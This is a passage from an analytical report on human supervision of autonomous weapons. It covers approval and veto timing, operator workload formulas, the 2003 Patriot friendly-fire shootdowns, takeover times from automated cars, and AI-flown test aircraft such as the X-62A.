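Planting test cases among real ones is a method from airport screening, and it may work less well for attacks. A screener who is fooled by a test searches a bag unnecessarily, but an army must ensure that approving a planted target cannot release a weapon. Operators might also approve a doubtful proposal because they think it is a test. Planting cases in realistic exercises would be safer, though people are more alert when they know they are in an exercise. Planted cases also can only contain mistakes that someone has thought of.

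### What a refusal rate can show

The share of proposals that operators refuse cannot by itself show whether they are rubber-stamping, though it is a tempting measure because the software can record it automatically. If operators approve 98 of every 100 proposals, a critic may conclude that they are rubber-stamping, and the army may answer that the software is good.

The table shows four imaginary operators who each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong.

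| Operator | Refusal rate | Wrong proposals refused | Correct proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully and makes no mistakes | 2% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| Refuses 20 at random | 2% | Usually none | About 20 of 980 |
| Refuses 200 at random | 20% | About 4 of 20 | About 196 of 980 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |

The first two operators have the same refusal rate, although one is perfect and the other is useless. The third looks independent but lets 16 of the 20 wrong attacks through. Even the fourth would have a flawless record if the software made no mistakes. So neither a low nor a high refusal rate shows how carefully an operator judges unless someone also knows how many proposals deserved refusal.

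An inspector can test an operator by planting proposals whose right answers are already known, then calculating how many wrong proposals the operator catches and how many good ones the operator blocks. A small test is weak evidence, because an operator who misses 14% of wrong proposals still has about a one in twenty chance of catching all 20 in a test. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence would require the operator to catch about 300 in a row.

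The refusal rate is more useful for spotting changes. If it falls from 6% to 1% in a week while the software and the kind of target stay the same, something has happened to the operators, and a commander should find out what. They may be exhausted, or someone may have told them to hurry. It also helps to compare the rate with the time spent on each proposal and with whether the operator opened any other source, since two operators can both refuse 1% of proposals even if only one of them checks a second source every time.

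## Supervising a weapon and vetoing its attacks

Under supervision with veto, an attack goes ahead unless a person intervenes, so the veto gives that person control only if they can finish checking the target while there is still time to stop the attack.

Four things have to happen before the veto window closes. The operator must notice what the weapon intends to attack, understand what the object is, and decide whether to stop the attack. The stop command must then take effect. As a sum, the condition is:

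time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect ≤ veto window

Suppose the veto window is 15 seconds. An operator needs 3 seconds to notice a proposed attack, 7 to understand it and 2 to decide, and the stop command takes 1 second to work. The total is 13 seconds, which leaves 2 to spare. If the operator is looking at another screen and notices the proposal 3 seconds later than usual, the total rises to 16 and the veto comes too late.

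An operator can always meet the deadline by skipping the second step, for example by glancing at the label "launcher" and moving on within 4 seconds without understanding anything. Planting wrong targets, as in tests of approval, would reveal operators who do this.

### Workload and window are separate limits

In the invented case of the loitering munitions, each of the 12 munitions proposes a target every 3 minutes, so the operator receives a proposal every 15 seconds. If each check takes 20 seconds, including the time for the stop command, the operator falls another 5 seconds behind with every proposal.

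Sending fewer munitions gives the operator more rest between checks but does not lengthen the 15-second window. With 4 munitions, a proposal comes every 45 seconds, which leaves 25 seconds of rest after each 20-second check. Every check still ends after the window has closed. The table adds a longer window to show how the two limits combine. Its figures are for evenly spaced proposals that the operator checks in order.

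| Munitions | A proposal every | Veto window | Result if a check takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | Every veto is too late, and the backlog grows |
| 4 | 45 seconds | 15 seconds | Every veto is too late, although the operator is idle more than half the time |
| 12 | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | The first nine vetoes are in time, the tenth is 5 seconds late |
| 4 | 45 seconds | 60 seconds | Every veto is in time |

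Adding a second operator would halve each operator's workload but would not lengthen the window for a veto. If the backlog keeps growing, a longer window would give the operator more time for each check without clearing it. An army that measured only how busy its operators were would conclude that the operator in the second row had plenty of spare capacity, even though that operator could not stop any attack.

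In practice, proposals arrive in clusters. If the 4 munitions begin their 3-minute cycles at random moments, about three in ten proposals will be followed by another within 20 seconds. A 60-second window is long enough to handle most of these clusters, because a person can check three simultaneous proposals in exactly 60 seconds, but would check a fourth too late.

The designers of a loitering munition can largely choose how long an operator has to veto an attack. If the munition circles for another 45 seconds after proposing a target, the operator has a full minute. In that time the target may drive away or the defenders may shoot the munition down, so the extra control means that some attacks fail.

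Designers could also add a hold button that pauses an attack while the operator checks it. Pressing the button might take 3 seconds, so even a 15-second window would be long enough to use it. But an operator who has too little time to check anything within the window would have to hold every attack, and none would go ahead until a person released it. The operator would then be approving each attack, with the delays that supervision with veto was supposed to avoid.

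### Estimating how many machines one person can manage

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one person can manage, which they call the fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. In the invented case, each munition needs 20 seconds of attention every 3 minutes, so its neglect time is 160 seconds. The fan-out is therefore 160 ÷ 20 + 1, or 9 munitions.

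Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, object that the formula assumes a person attends to each machine the moment it needs help. In practice a machine may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

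If each munition waits an average of 20 seconds, the estimate falls from 9 to 5. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a prediction. They also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, an operator whose checks take 20 seconds each could supervise six munitions, which would take up 67% of the time, but not seven.

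Even the corrected formula underestimates the harm of delay for vetoes, because it treats waiting as a loss of efficiency. That is reasonable for a drone that circles until somebody gives it a new route, but a late veto cannot stop an attack. So how often the wait is too long matters more than the average wait. Suppose an operator has 50 seconds to veto each proposed attack and needs 20 seconds to check it. If half of the proposals wait 0 seconds and half wait 40, the average wait is 20 seconds, which leaves enough time for the check. But half of the vetoes will come 10 seconds late.

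### Experiments with missiles and drones

Cummings and Guerlain had already run an experiment to find the point at which operators fail. They asked 42 U.S. Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

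These figures come from one task and should not be read as a general limit. The missiles largely flew themselves, and the sailors had to give them new targets without judging whether each target was lawful. An operator who had to check a picture for civilians could presumably handle fewer missiles.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment included a real veto. Twelve people, nine of them reserve officer trainees or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, they completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

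Each participant used one of four versions of the software, with three people assigned to each version. Three versions gave information or advice, and the participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically when the rules of the simulation allowed it, but gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each action.

Waiting was a serious problem with all four. In an average session, drones waited 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. For the busier session, including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%. The software with the veto had the smallest reduction, so automatic firing helped but did not remove the problem.

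Computer warnings did not always help. One version of the display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested delaying some attacks. In the busier session, its users became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they neglected the drones, and they scored worst of all. An army might well add a similar display to try to make supervision easier.

In the summary of a longer report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) write that the veto version performed best on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets. Their results do not support the second claim. Participants made only eight such errors across all the sessions, and the differences between the four kinds of software were not statistically significant. With three people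 using each version, the experiment could hardly have settled the question.

The evidence about tempo is stronger. Seven of the eight errors occurred in the busier session, a significant difference. In each case, the operator had received a message, with an audible alert, that commanders had removed the target from the list. These operators had the information they needed, and those using the veto version had 30 seconds to act on it. There were nominally 36 chances to make this mistake in the busier session, three per person, and about one in five ended in an attack that should not have happened.

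A 2002 comparison by Ruff and colleagues favoured approval over veto. Participants supervised several simulated aircraft while looking for targets, and they did better when the software asked for consent than when it acted unless they objected, or when they controlled everything by hand. Mitchell and colleagues were surprised to get a different result. The version of their software closest to asking for consent did worst, probably because it also displayed the distracting schedule advice. Together, the two experiments suggest that the design of the display can matter as much as the choice between approval and veto, so an army cannot assume that either is better without testing its own equipment.

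### One commander and a hundred robots

Much larger groups of machines took part in OFFSET, a programme of the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In its final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a U.S. Army base, two commanders took turns directing a swarm of small ground vehicles and drones through a virtual-reality headset. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

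The commanders chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, instead of steering each robot. The software then picked suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes. Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football, according to Oregon State University.

The researchers continuously estimated each commander's workload by combining measurements of its mental, auditory, physical and speech components with values from a separate model of visual workload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates indicated overload. Adams and colleagues report that the workload often crossed the threshold, but IEEE Spectrum describes the overloads as brief. The commanders still completed their missions.

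This is good evidence that one trained person can assign work to a large swarm, but weak evidence that one person can veto its attacks. The organisers had put printed patterns, similar to QR codes, around the town to stand for fighters, civilians, bombs and important targets. The robots looked up each pattern's meaning in a table, so a commander did not have to work out whether a man was holding a rifle or a shovel, which is the slowest part of a veto.

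A low average also does not show when the overload occurred. On a three-hour shift, 3.2% is just under six minutes. Those minutes would hardly matter if they were spread over quiet periods, but if they came when the swarm met the enemy, 23 consecutive 15-second windows could open and close in that time.

Adams and colleagues helped build the system they evaluated, and only two people commanded the swarm in the final exercise. The interface was designed for fast, reliable data links, but individual vehicles lost contact when they had no line of sight to the base station. A test of vetoes would need robots that propose attacks on realistic objects, some of them civilian, at moments the commander cannot predict. Researchers could then count how many wrong attacks the commander stops in time with 10, 30 or 100 robots.

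### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The most instructive failures came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves attacks, and an automatic mode, in which an operator supervises the weapon and can veto its attacks. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience of air-defence systems, writes that an engineer told him the manufacturer had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit at that height, whereas Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and airliners.

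The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's stored profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the Patriot crew. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

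The crew had very little information to check the computer's answer against, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have a full picture of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals that could have shown the aircraft was friendly. The other signal failed because of a fault in the Tornado, probably in a power supply, and the cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault to the aircrew.

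British investigators also criticised the target profile. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

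DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes of the shootdown.

It is unclear whether the crew approved this attack or failed to veto it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley describes an army that had come to rely on automatic mode. In either case, the crew had enough time to notice, decide and act. They had one minute, four times as long as the window in the invented example. But they could not identify the object, because they lacked most of the information that might have contradicted the computer. Waiting could have produced better information, but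 it could also have killed them if the object had been a missile.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before each engagement, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard failed when a Patriot shot down the second aircraft, a U.S. Navy F-18.

Electromagnetic interference had made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the place where its target should have been, then found the F-18 and destroyed it.

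Because of the safeguard, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A person supervising an automatic weapon needs to know what it will do if nobody intervenes, and here that depended on a setting at another site. A display at headquarters showing "will fire when ready" might have prevented the mistake.

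An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch, and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an F-18. Formally, the attack could still be vetoed while the interceptor was in flight, but someone who believes that the weapon is attacking the right target has little reason to veto it.

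Hawley blames the Army more than the crews because it had trusted the system naively and, after the 1991 Gulf War, had reduced the training and experience of its operators. He argues that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require. American policy called for "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console.

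Hawley is also pessimistic about what training can achieve. Crews have to watch a screen for hours while nothing happens, then make the right decision within a minute. People are very bad at this, and he suspects it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably. They also have difficulty regaining awareness quickly enough to take over.

Hawley had warned the Army about these risks in 1992, so he has a reason to see the shootdowns as proving him right. But the British board independently found that crews had learned to trust the system too much. Hawley also reports that new training after the war taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but similar errors continued in Army tests, especially when events departed from the script.

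Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, 2 of which hit friendly aircraft. This ratio is a poor measure of how often Patriot misidentified aircraft, because it leaves out the friendly flights at which the batteries did not fire. But it shows how much damage a few errors can do when a battery fires so rarely.

### Defending against missiles

After the F-18 was lost, the U.S. Air Force, which had authority over the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This strict form of approval would have prevented both shootdowns if the Air Force had recognised its own side's aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

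An operator may be unable to veto individual launches because the time needed to check a target, added to the interceptor's flight time, can exceed the time before the missile arrives. Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km away that travels at 1 km per second. It will arrive in 30 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. If the interceptor has to leave within 10 seconds, there is no time for a 20-second check. If 20 missiles arrive together, a single operator has half a second for each.

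The crew can still switch the whole system off, but then it also stops shooting at the real missiles. A crew under attack will be very reluctant to do that for the sake of one doubtful object. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Designers can do better by letting a crew exclude one direction, altitude or type of object while the rest of the defence continues. Such exclusions take effect before the next object appears, so they do not depend on anyone reacting within seconds.

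A limit on the types of object a weapon may attack depends on the machine classifying objects correctly. The batteries that shot down the F-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, a setting that should have excluded aircraft. But the system fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor then found the aircraft by itself. A limit on where the weapon could attack would have been safer, provided that pilots knew where not to fly and the interceptor could not follow an aircraft outside the area.

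So control over activation and limits can replace individual vetoes, but only when the people who set the limits also control or know what else is in the air. A warship's crew on the open sea can often make sure of this before switching to automatic mode, but the crew of a Patriot battery beside a busy air base cannot do so alone. Before the Tornado was shot down, planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the battery's field of fire, and someone could have checked each aircraft's identification signal after take-off. There were hours to take these precautions, compared with a minute to veto the attack. British commanders later recommended checking identification signals after take-off.

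Activation should also end when the reason for it no longer applies. A crew that switches to automatic mode because it expects an attack at night should have to renew that decision in the morning, when the attack may be over and friendly aircraft are returning. It should also have to renew the decision if the target profile or the airspace changes, since either change can undermine the crew's original judgement.

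Hawley, despite his criticism, supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks because people trying to supervise each engagement would be overwhelmed. An operator who distrusts the machine and intervenes too often can also cause deaths among the people the system is supposed to protect. Requiring a working veto for every interception would greatly weaken the defence for the sake of a check that the crew could not carry out.

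But this argument makes testing before activation more important, because the crew will not be able to correct many errors afterwards. The American directive exempts such defences from senior review, which is hard to justify if their only supervision is a veto that nobody can use in time. Reviewers could at least check whether the crew can stop an individual engagement and, if not, what protects friendly and civilian aircraft.

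The exception should also depend on the time available, not on whether an army calls a weapon defensive. A slow attack drone flying at 180 km/h takes 200 seconds to cover 10 km. An operator at a base has time to look at a single approaching drone and even to ask another unit whether it is friendly. If 50 approach together, one operator has 4 seconds for each. A base could therefore require approval for single slow objects and allow automatic fire only when too many arrive at once to check. A person who knows how long a check takes would set that number in advance.

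## Handing control between machine and operator

A handover is the transfer of a task between a person and a machine, or between two operators. For example, operators at a base might approve each attack on a single drone, but switch to automatic fire when 50 drones arrive together and take back control later.

Taking over from a machine demands more of an operator than vetoing an attack. An operator can veto an attack while knowing little about the scene, but someone who takes over a munition in mid-search has to steer it, find the object again and decide whether to attack.

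### The steps of a handover

Suppose a loitering munition is following a truck when smoke drifts across the road. Passing the task to its operator takes five steps:

1. The software detects that it has reached a limit, because its camera no longer shows the truck clearly.
2. It alerts the operator.
3. The screen shows where the munition is, what it was doing and why it cannot continue.
4. The operator accepts control.
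5. Authority changes, so the munition follows the operator's commands and the software can no longer start an attack.

If nobody accepts in time, the munition needs a safe default, such as climbing away from the road and circling.

The weakest step in a handover is detecting that the machine has reached its limit, because software can hand over only the problems it detects. The Patriot computer that mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003 had matched the aircraft to a stored missile profile, so nothing would have triggered a handover. An army therefore still has to supervise a machine that is designed to alert someone when it fails.

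The takeover alert is easier to design well. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars and found that drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert or none. Another review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found that alerts shortened takeovers by 64.7% and head-up displays by 14.8%.

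### Losing track while only watching

People who monitor a machine tend to lose track of what is going on. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) is the classic account of this. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and studied what happened when it failed. Poor awareness of the situation went together with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people who work out a route themselves build up a picture of it that they don't get from watching a computer do it. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

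If passivity is the cause, leaving operators part of the work might help more than telling them to concentrate. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested arrangements between manual control and full automation. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but when it failed, they found it harder to recover because they had been removed from that part of the task. So an operator who chooses every target but never flies the munition may fly it badly when the software fails. Regular manual practice would help, but it would use up some of the labour that the automation saved.

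### How long drivers take

Most measured takeover times come from cars. Zhang and colleagues define takeover time as the time from an alert or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages they cite range from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown.

Urgency explains much of that spread. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers evidently use some of the extra time, and a review by Radlmayr and Bengler concluded that they also take over better when they have more of it. A fast takeover is therefore weak evidence that the driver was ready. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully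 distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds was adequate.

Average takeover times also obscure how slow some people are. In Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment, 26 drivers in a simulated car at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent (Claims Journal, 2017). The slowest figure may overstate the time people need in an emergency. But the requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). An air-defence crew may watch a screen for hours before anything happens, so it may respond more slowly than the drivers did.

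Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that collisions come from unusually slow takeovers, which an average across the 129 studies does not show. They add that the analysis measured how soon drivers acted but not how well.

### Seconds to judge a target

A driver who takes over from an automated car can brake at once, and braking is often right even before the driver understands the problem. The equivalent for a weapon is to stop the attack. To continue the attack, an operator has to identify the object, decide whether it is a lawful target and look for civilians nearby.

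Even on a road, drivers take longer to understand the situation than to grab the wheel. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies, with simple perception at the fast end and more complex tasks taking longer. Drivers can also see the road through the windscreen if the car's sensors fail, whereas the munition's operator may have only the smoky picture that the software could not interpret.

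Suppose the munition flies at 40 metres a second (144 km/h) and its operator has been watching another one. If the operator needs 10 seconds to reorient, the munition covers 400 metres before the operator starts to assess the target. It flies another 800 metres during a 20-second check. If the alert sounds when the truck is 1,000 metres ahead, the munition reaches it after 25 seconds, 5 seconds before the operator finishes checking.

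The table applies the same times to other speeds.

| Machine | Speed | Distance in a 10-second reorientation | Distance including a 20-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 9 m/s | 90 m | 270 m |
| Loitering munition | 40 m/s | 400 m | 1,200 m |
| Combat jet | 250 m/s | 2,500 m | 7,500 m |

It would be a mistake to assume that every operator takes control in the average time. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 1.9 seconds and the slowest took 25.7. At 40 metres a second, those times correspond to 76 and 1,028 metres of travel.

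These distances are a problem only if the munition keeps flying towards its target while the operator reorients. If it circles instead, the attack is delayed and the operator may lose the truck.

### Practice dogfights with safety pilots

The best-known military trials with a person ready to take over used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified by the U.S. Air Force for experiments. DARPA (2023), which funded the work, describes the first flights in which AI agents, programs trained to fly the aircraft, controlled the jet with a safety pilot on board. The jet made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). Two pilots monitored the systems and switched between agents from different developers, but never had to take over.

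The trials ended with practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never did so during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over one second apart. No pilot could have noticed a mistake at that distance, taken over and turned away in time.

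Most of the protection must therefore have come from elsewhere. The Air Current describes the aircraft's automatic system of "safety trips", which monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and only then transfers control to the pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because the situation still looks bad at first.

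The most useful lesson for weapons is that the aircraft reaches a safe state before the pilot has to do anything, so a slow response does little more than delay the test. A munition could work the same way by breaking off its attack before it alerts the operator.

Testers can also build a margin into the flight plan. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a safety analysis for flight tests with two aircraft, calls for buffer space in which a safety pilot can recover if a test goes wrong. Its scenarios are all planned in advance and some are scripted, but in combat an enemy will not respect such a buffer.

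The absence of takeovers is limited evidence of reliability. A fault that forced a takeover on one flight in ten would have about an 11% chance of not appearing in 21 flights. The claim also covers only the pilots' decisions to intervene, so it does not rule out automatic trips that passed control to them. Since no pilot chose to take over, the dogfights provided no measurement of how long a takeover takes. The results of the fights are classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

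Later tests expanded what the software does. In April 2026, AI agents flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, using a live infrared sensor (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The target was a T-38 jet (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). In a parallel programme, the Air Force tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its user (U.S. Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, 2026). If such rules work, people will have to take over in a hurry less often. In July 2026, the Air Force began flights and autonomy tests with other modified F-16s (Stassis, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, 2026).

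Sweden has run a similar trial with an ordinary fighter, the Gripen E. Over three flights in May and June 2025, software called Centaur flew the aircraft in simulated long-range combat, and the testers cut off command data in some runs, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). A pilot stayed on board to take over if necessary. The manufacturer, Saab (2025), states that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", whereas Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that it issued fire commands. The difference had no consequences with simulated weapons, but in combat it would determine whether the pilot had kept the decision to attack or handed it over along with the flying.

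### Aircraft without a pilot on board

A safety pilot is always aboard the X-62A, FlightGlobal reports. The pilot can feel the aircraft move and needs no radio link to the controls. Operators of the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside its fighters, have neither advantage.

An operator was "on the loop" during the first flights of Anduril's YFQ-44A (Taylor, 2025, *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*). The General Atomics YFQ-42A later flew for four hours under a single operator on the ground (Oxford, 2026, *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program*). The operator sent it mission-level commands, like those a pilot might give a wingman. The Air Force may not be able to maintain a ratio of one operator per aircraft across the 1,000 such aircraft it plans.

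The Air Force is also testing control from the cockpit of another fighter. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone through manoeuvres, patrols and mock attacks, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026). In an earlier demonstration the pilot had used a tablet. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

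These flights show that a pilot can give a drone orders while flying a fighter. They are much weaker evidence that the pilot could take over a task when the drone's software fails, because the pilot, like the distracted drivers, is busy with something else, in this case flying the fighter. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing another visual task, and a pilot with a tablet is doing both.

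Some failures also leave no time for a handover. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The aircraft was so close to the ground that a remote operator would have had very little time to understand the fault, let alone correct it.

### Soldiers and robotic vehicles

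The U.S. Army's experiments with robotic combat vehicles needed far more people per machine. Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* reports that soldiers in two control vehicles manoeuvred four robotic ones during a month-long experiment at Fort Carson in 2020. According to Shephard's *Recent trials help RCV thinking to evolve*, the general in charge concluded that such teams would make units more effective once the technology, including reliable wireless control, matured. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (2021) describes the Army's tests of protected radio links that year. The Army then designed a second soldier experiment to expose the prototypes' weaknesses.

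At Fort Irwin in 2024, five soldiers controlled two robots from one vehicle. One soldier drove the vehicle, and two operated each robot. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* reports that the vehicle had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 metres of the robots on open ground. Among trees or buildings, the distance could shrink to 500 metres, which put the operators within range of the weapons the robots were supposed to face for them.

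The Army needed so many operators because its software could not yet handle most of the driving. In DARPA's exercise at Fort Campbell, a swarm commander could direct around a hundred robots because the software chose their routes. If the software had failed and ten of those robots had needed drivers at once, one commander could not have driven them all. The number of people needed to supervise working automation is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to take over from it.

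The radio link also adds a delay. Major General Glenn Dean told Breaking Defense that satellites could extend the link's range, but that soldiers driving a robot at 20 mph might overcorrect its steering if the delay exceeded about 250 milliseconds. At that speed, a vehicle travels just over 2 metres in a quarter of a second. Dean thought the delay was unimportant for most tasks but mattered when firing on the move, because the round could miss its target and hit something else. Operators who take over a weapon through such a link need time to adjust to the delay as well as to the scene.

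### Giving control back

Returning a weapon to automatic mode deserves as much care as taking over. Suppose an operator takes over a munition, recognises a suspected launcher as a fire engine and moves on. If the software does not store that rejection, it may select the fire engine again as soon as the operator hands control back. The area or the target list may also have changed. An operator who switches a weapon back to automatic is in effect releasing it again, and should see its authorised limits before confirming. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* reports that somebody had to switch on the autonomy mode at a ground console during the YFQ-42A's test flight. Requiring a deliberate act like this is better than having the mode resume by itself when the operator lets go of the stick.

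People also misread which mode a machine is in. Endsley gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an assumed approach speed of 140 knots, that angle is a descent of about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as intended. The pilots had control, but the same digits meant something different in each mode. The Patriot batteries that shot down an American F-18 had the same weakness, because the order to ready the launchers had a different effect in automatic mode.

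Some software is designed to let a person and a machine share control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system for the X-62A that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within safe limits. It passed all 14 of its test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Blending avoids an abrupt handover and is suitable for preventing crashes. But it is a poor fit for the decision to attack, because if a pilot's command and a computer's correction together aim a gun, neither alone explains where it fired.

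Transfers between operators can go wrong even when the machine works correctly. For example, an outgoing operator might see a bus full of people stop behind a shed ten minutes before a shift change. If the bus is still out of view at the handover, the incoming operator sees only a launcher in the yard. The outgoing operator has to pass on what they know that the screen no longer shows.

Each operator might also think the other is in charge. Pilots in a shared cockpit deal with this by having one offer control and the other say aloud that they have it. For a weapon, the software should also accept attack commands from only one console at a time. The stop command should work from every console, so that nobody has to accept control of a weapon before stopping it.

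### What a rule could require

A rule on handovers could start by setting a minimum time between the alert and the moment the operator has to act. This should be long enough for the whole task, including checking the target. An army would have to measure how long its own crews take after hours of uneventful watching, and choose a figure that nearly all of them can meet. If the average is 15 seconds and the rule allows 15, roughly half the handovers will fail. When the machine cannot predict a problem early enough to give the operator the minimum time, it should break off the attack first and hand over afterwards, as the X-62A does with its flight controls.

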